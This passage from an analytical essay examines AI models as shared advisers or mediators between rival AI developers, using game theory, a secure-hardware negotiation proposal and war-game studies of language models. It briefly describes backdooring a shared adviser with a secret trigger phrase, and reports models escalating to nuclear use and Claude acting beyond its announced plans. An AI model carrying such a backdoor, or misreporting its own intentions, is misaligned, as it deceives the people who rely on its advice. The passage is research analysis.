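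The model also assumes that both sides know what a settlement is worth to them. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) studies parties that learn this only gradually. In its model, a mediator who goes back and forth between them can always reach an efficient settlement, while one who follows a fixed, one-time procedure cannot. A language model could do this back-and-forth mediation at little expense.

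### Whose side the adviser is on

In Kydd's model, a mediator has independent but imperfect information about one side's willingness to fight. It advises the other side, which must decide how much to concede. Fear of a fight makes that side concede more, which makes war less likely. A mediator that cares only about peace will therefore always warn that the opponent is ready to fight, so its warning carries no information.

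A listener can believe a mediator's warning only if the mediator partly shares the listener's interests, because such a mediator would tell the listener if a smaller concession were safe. The mediator's bias toward the listener has to be strong enough to outweigh its wish for peace, but not so strong that it would rather risk war than see a concession the listener would be willing to make.

Kydd contrasts two cases. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, had his envoy tell Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falklands. Haig sympathized with Britain, and the rulers did not believe the warning, though it was true. In 1999 Serbia accepted NATO's terms after Russia, which was friendlier to Serbia, warned of a ground invasion. Fey and Ramsay accept Kydd's theory but stress that it depends on the mediator having independent information.

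An AI adviser built only to prevent dangerous steps would have the same credibility problem as the mediator that cares only about peace. Kuang and colleagues found that players trusted a neutral adviser more than an interested one. This need not contradict Kydd, because their neutral adviser had no stake, while Kydd's neutral mediator still suffers if war breaks out. In both studies, advice stops being persuasive when the adviser would have given it anyway.

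Reassuring rivals requires a different kind of adviser. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, finds that a mediator can't build trust if it is biased toward one side or wants only cooperation. In a single round of talks, the mediator has to care about the issue, have moderate preferences, and not stand to lose too much from conflict. This result is closer to the stag hunt, where a developer needs to hear that its rival will hold back, not that its rival is ready to fight.

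### Ownership and tampering

A company would probably find a warning more convincing if it came from a model built in its own country. A Chinese developer might suspect that an American model advising it to wait was protecting an American lead, and an American developer might have the same worry about a Chinese model. Each could use its own country's model, but then they would no longer share a common signal. As a compromise, they could give one model from each country the same evidence and publish both answers.

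The owner of a shared model could also tamper with it, either by training it to behave normally except when a secret phrase appears or by adding hidden instructions to the service. Suppose the genuine adviser recommends restraint half the time and the rival always obeys it, while a compromised adviser always tells developer A to restrain so that the rival can proceed alone. In the stag hunt, A should follow advice to restrain only if, before receiving it, A thought the chance of tampering was at most 1 in 15. If the genuine adviser recommends restraint only one time in ten, the limit falls to 1 in 71.

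Even an owner that never alters the advice might read what the rival tells the adviser. A company that suspects this will tell the adviser what it would tell its rival directly, so the advantage of confidential mediation disappears.

### A negotiator in secure hardware

One proposal for AI laboratories tries to solve the confidentiality problem by running a language model in a trusted execution environment. This hardware isolates a program even from the machine's owner and produces cryptographic evidence, called attestation, of which code is running. Each laboratory approves the code and the model's instructions, then encrypts and sends its real terms. For example, a laboratory might agree to pause training above a certain scale if its competitors do the same, but ask for an exception for safety research.

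The model outputs only whether a deal is possible and, if so, its minimum conditions. If no deal is possible, the system deletes everything, and no laboratory learns who blocked the deal. Cryptographers already have methods for computing a result from secret inputs without a trusted machine, but these suit well-defined calculations. A language model could interpret terms written in ordinary language and suggest compromises.

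The proposal's author calls it a conceptual sketch, had not tested it, and concedes that the system can't ensure that anyone keeps the deal, that the model may have subtle biases, that laboratories may submit false terms, and that those with the most bargaining power may refuse to take part. Suggested remedies include using simpler models or requiring several models to agree. Attestation would not reveal a bias, because it shows which model is running, not how training shaped it.

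Developers misreporting their terms is a serious problem even if the hardware is perfect. Suppose a joint pause creates a benefit of 10 for two developers to divide, and the least each will accept is privately known and equally likely to be 2 or 6. Each reports its minimum to the system, which gives both their minimums and splits the rest equally. If both are honest, they fail to agree only when both need 6, which happens 25 percent of the time.

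But if its rival is honest, a developer that needs 2 does better by claiming 6, averaging 2.5 above its real minimum instead of 2. In the symmetric equilibrium, developers that need 2 lie a third of the time, and talks fail 44 percent of the time.

A different rule would make honesty the better choice again. If only one developer claims 6, the system could give it 6 and the other developer 4. A developer that needs 2 would then get an average of 2.5 more than its minimum by telling the truth, but only 2 more by lying. The hardware can prove that the system is using this rule, but someone has to design the rule first.

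The system would also have to limit how often a developer can submit. If a rival's secret limit is one of 64 possible pause lengths and the rival doesn't change its submission, a developer can find that limit with six yes-or-no answers. Allowing only one submission prevents this, but it also rules out the gradual exploration in Gottardi and Mezzetti's model.

### What language models advise in a crisis

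Experiments can partly show whether a model would advise restraint in the first place. Researchers have tested language models in simulated international crises since at least 2024, when Rivera and colleagues had five models run invented nations for 14 simulated days. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), these models chose among 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a conflict, and all were prone to sudden escalation.

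In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides publicly announced what they intended to do, then chose their real actions at the same time. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear threats | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
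| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning in one of its two cases and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. To represent accidents, the simulation sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one, and it escalated both of these choices to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing.

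Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may partly explain the difference. The models were also trying to win, which differs from advising two parties that both want to avoid disaster.

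They did not reliably report their own plans either. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low, but it usually went further than it had announced once the conflict reached the nuclear level. If companies let AI agents report to a shared adviser on their behalf, the honesty constraints would have to hold for the agents too.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing advice in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts, and varied which state the model was advising. Each model answered every version five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM) of answers, and nearly all of these recommendations were for threats.

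The models' country of origin did not explain the differences, since ERNIE, GLM and the second most escalatory model, DeepSeek, are all Chinese. Models that were cautious in a crisis also did not necessarily cooperate on arms control. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven. GLM declined 72 percent of the time and ERNIE 41 percent.

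The models may be less opposed to agreements than those refusals suggest. When Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of the arms control questions with "none of the above" as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation each time. An adviser on AI restraint would probably do better if the question allowed the answer "restrain if your rival does".

The rate of nuclear recommendations depended heavily on which state the model was advising. Averaged across models, it was 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. This may partly reflect real differences in the states' strategies, since the models often referred to national policies. Still, two rivals that consult the same model can't assume it is equally cautious with both.

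### The effect of a shared tilt

If a model is biased the same way with both rivals, the effect depends on the direction of the bias. In the earlier danger model, where a disaster means a loss of 20, suppose half of all steps carry a 10 percent risk of disaster and the rest carry none. After a warning from an accurate adviser, a developer will restrain itself if it is at least 50 percent sure that its rival will too. If the adviser also warns about half of the harmless steps, the risk after a warning is only 6.7 percent, and the developer needs to be 75 percent sure. If it warns about every step, the developer needs to be completely sure.

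Excessive caution weakens each warning, but an adviser that leans toward escalation might give no warning for half of the dangerous steps. When it gives no warning, the danger averages 3.3 percent, too low to make restraint worthwhile, so both developers proceed. On a quarter of all steps, therefore, both proceed even though the real danger is 10 percent.

In chicken, developers who know about a tilt in the adviser's recommendations will partly counteract it. If the adviser too often tells both to proceed, a developer that hears "proceed" will fear a collision and restrain. If it too often tells both to restrain, a developer that hears "restrain" will proceed. In the stag hunt, the developers' responses don't counteract the tilt, because a developer that expects its rival to hear "proceed" has more reason to proceed itself.

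### Asking another model

A developer that dislikes the advice can ask a different model. The obedience constraints assume that a developer learns nothing beyond its own recommendation before it acts. If it also consults a second model, restraint has to be worthwhile after each answer that model might give, not just on average.

Suppose the shared adviser recommends restraint and leaves both developers with an estimated danger of 6 percent. A developer that is certain that its rival will also restrain gains 0.2 by restraining. It then consults another model, which reveals whether the danger is really 8 or 4 percent, each equally likely. At 8 percent, the developer gains 0.6 by restraining, but at 4 percent it would lose 0.2, so it proceeds half the time.

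The rival is affected even if it consults nobody else. It can now be only 50 percent sure that the developer will hold back, and at a danger of 6 percent it would need to be 83 percent sure to hold back itself, so it proceeds too. The developer can foresee this, and will then proceed even if the second opinion puts the danger at 8 percent. A vague report that could have sustained restraint therefore fails once a company can get the details elsewhere.

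Companies may also seek approval from other models. Suppose a rival hears "restrain", asks other models, and proceeds if any of them approves the step. If each model independently approves 10 percent of the time, a rival that asks one still restrains 90 percent of the time, which is enough to sustain restraint in the stag hunt. Asking two lowers that to 81 percent, which is too low.

A party might get permission just by asking the same model again. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, all five answers to the same question agreed only 43 percent of the time, and 24 percent of the time a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others.

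Competition between advisers could also change how they behave. *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) shows that when several principals each design a mechanism for the same agents, a principal can protect itself better against its competitors by privately telling agents different things about how its mechanism works. Advisers competing for clients might have a similar incentive to tell clients different things about their rules, but rivals can rely on an adviser's rule only if it is common knowledge among them.

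Two developers could agree in advance on a panel of two models, one chosen by each, and hold back unless both approve the step. If each model wrongly approves a dangerous step 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both do so only 1 percent of the time, although the panel would also block more harmless steps. Neither developer could stop the other from privately asking another model, so the agreement would be most secure when the danger is well above the level where restraint stops being worthwhile. If the estimated danger is 20 percent, another opinion would have to bring it below 5 percent before a developer that was sure its rival would hold back would gain by proceeding.
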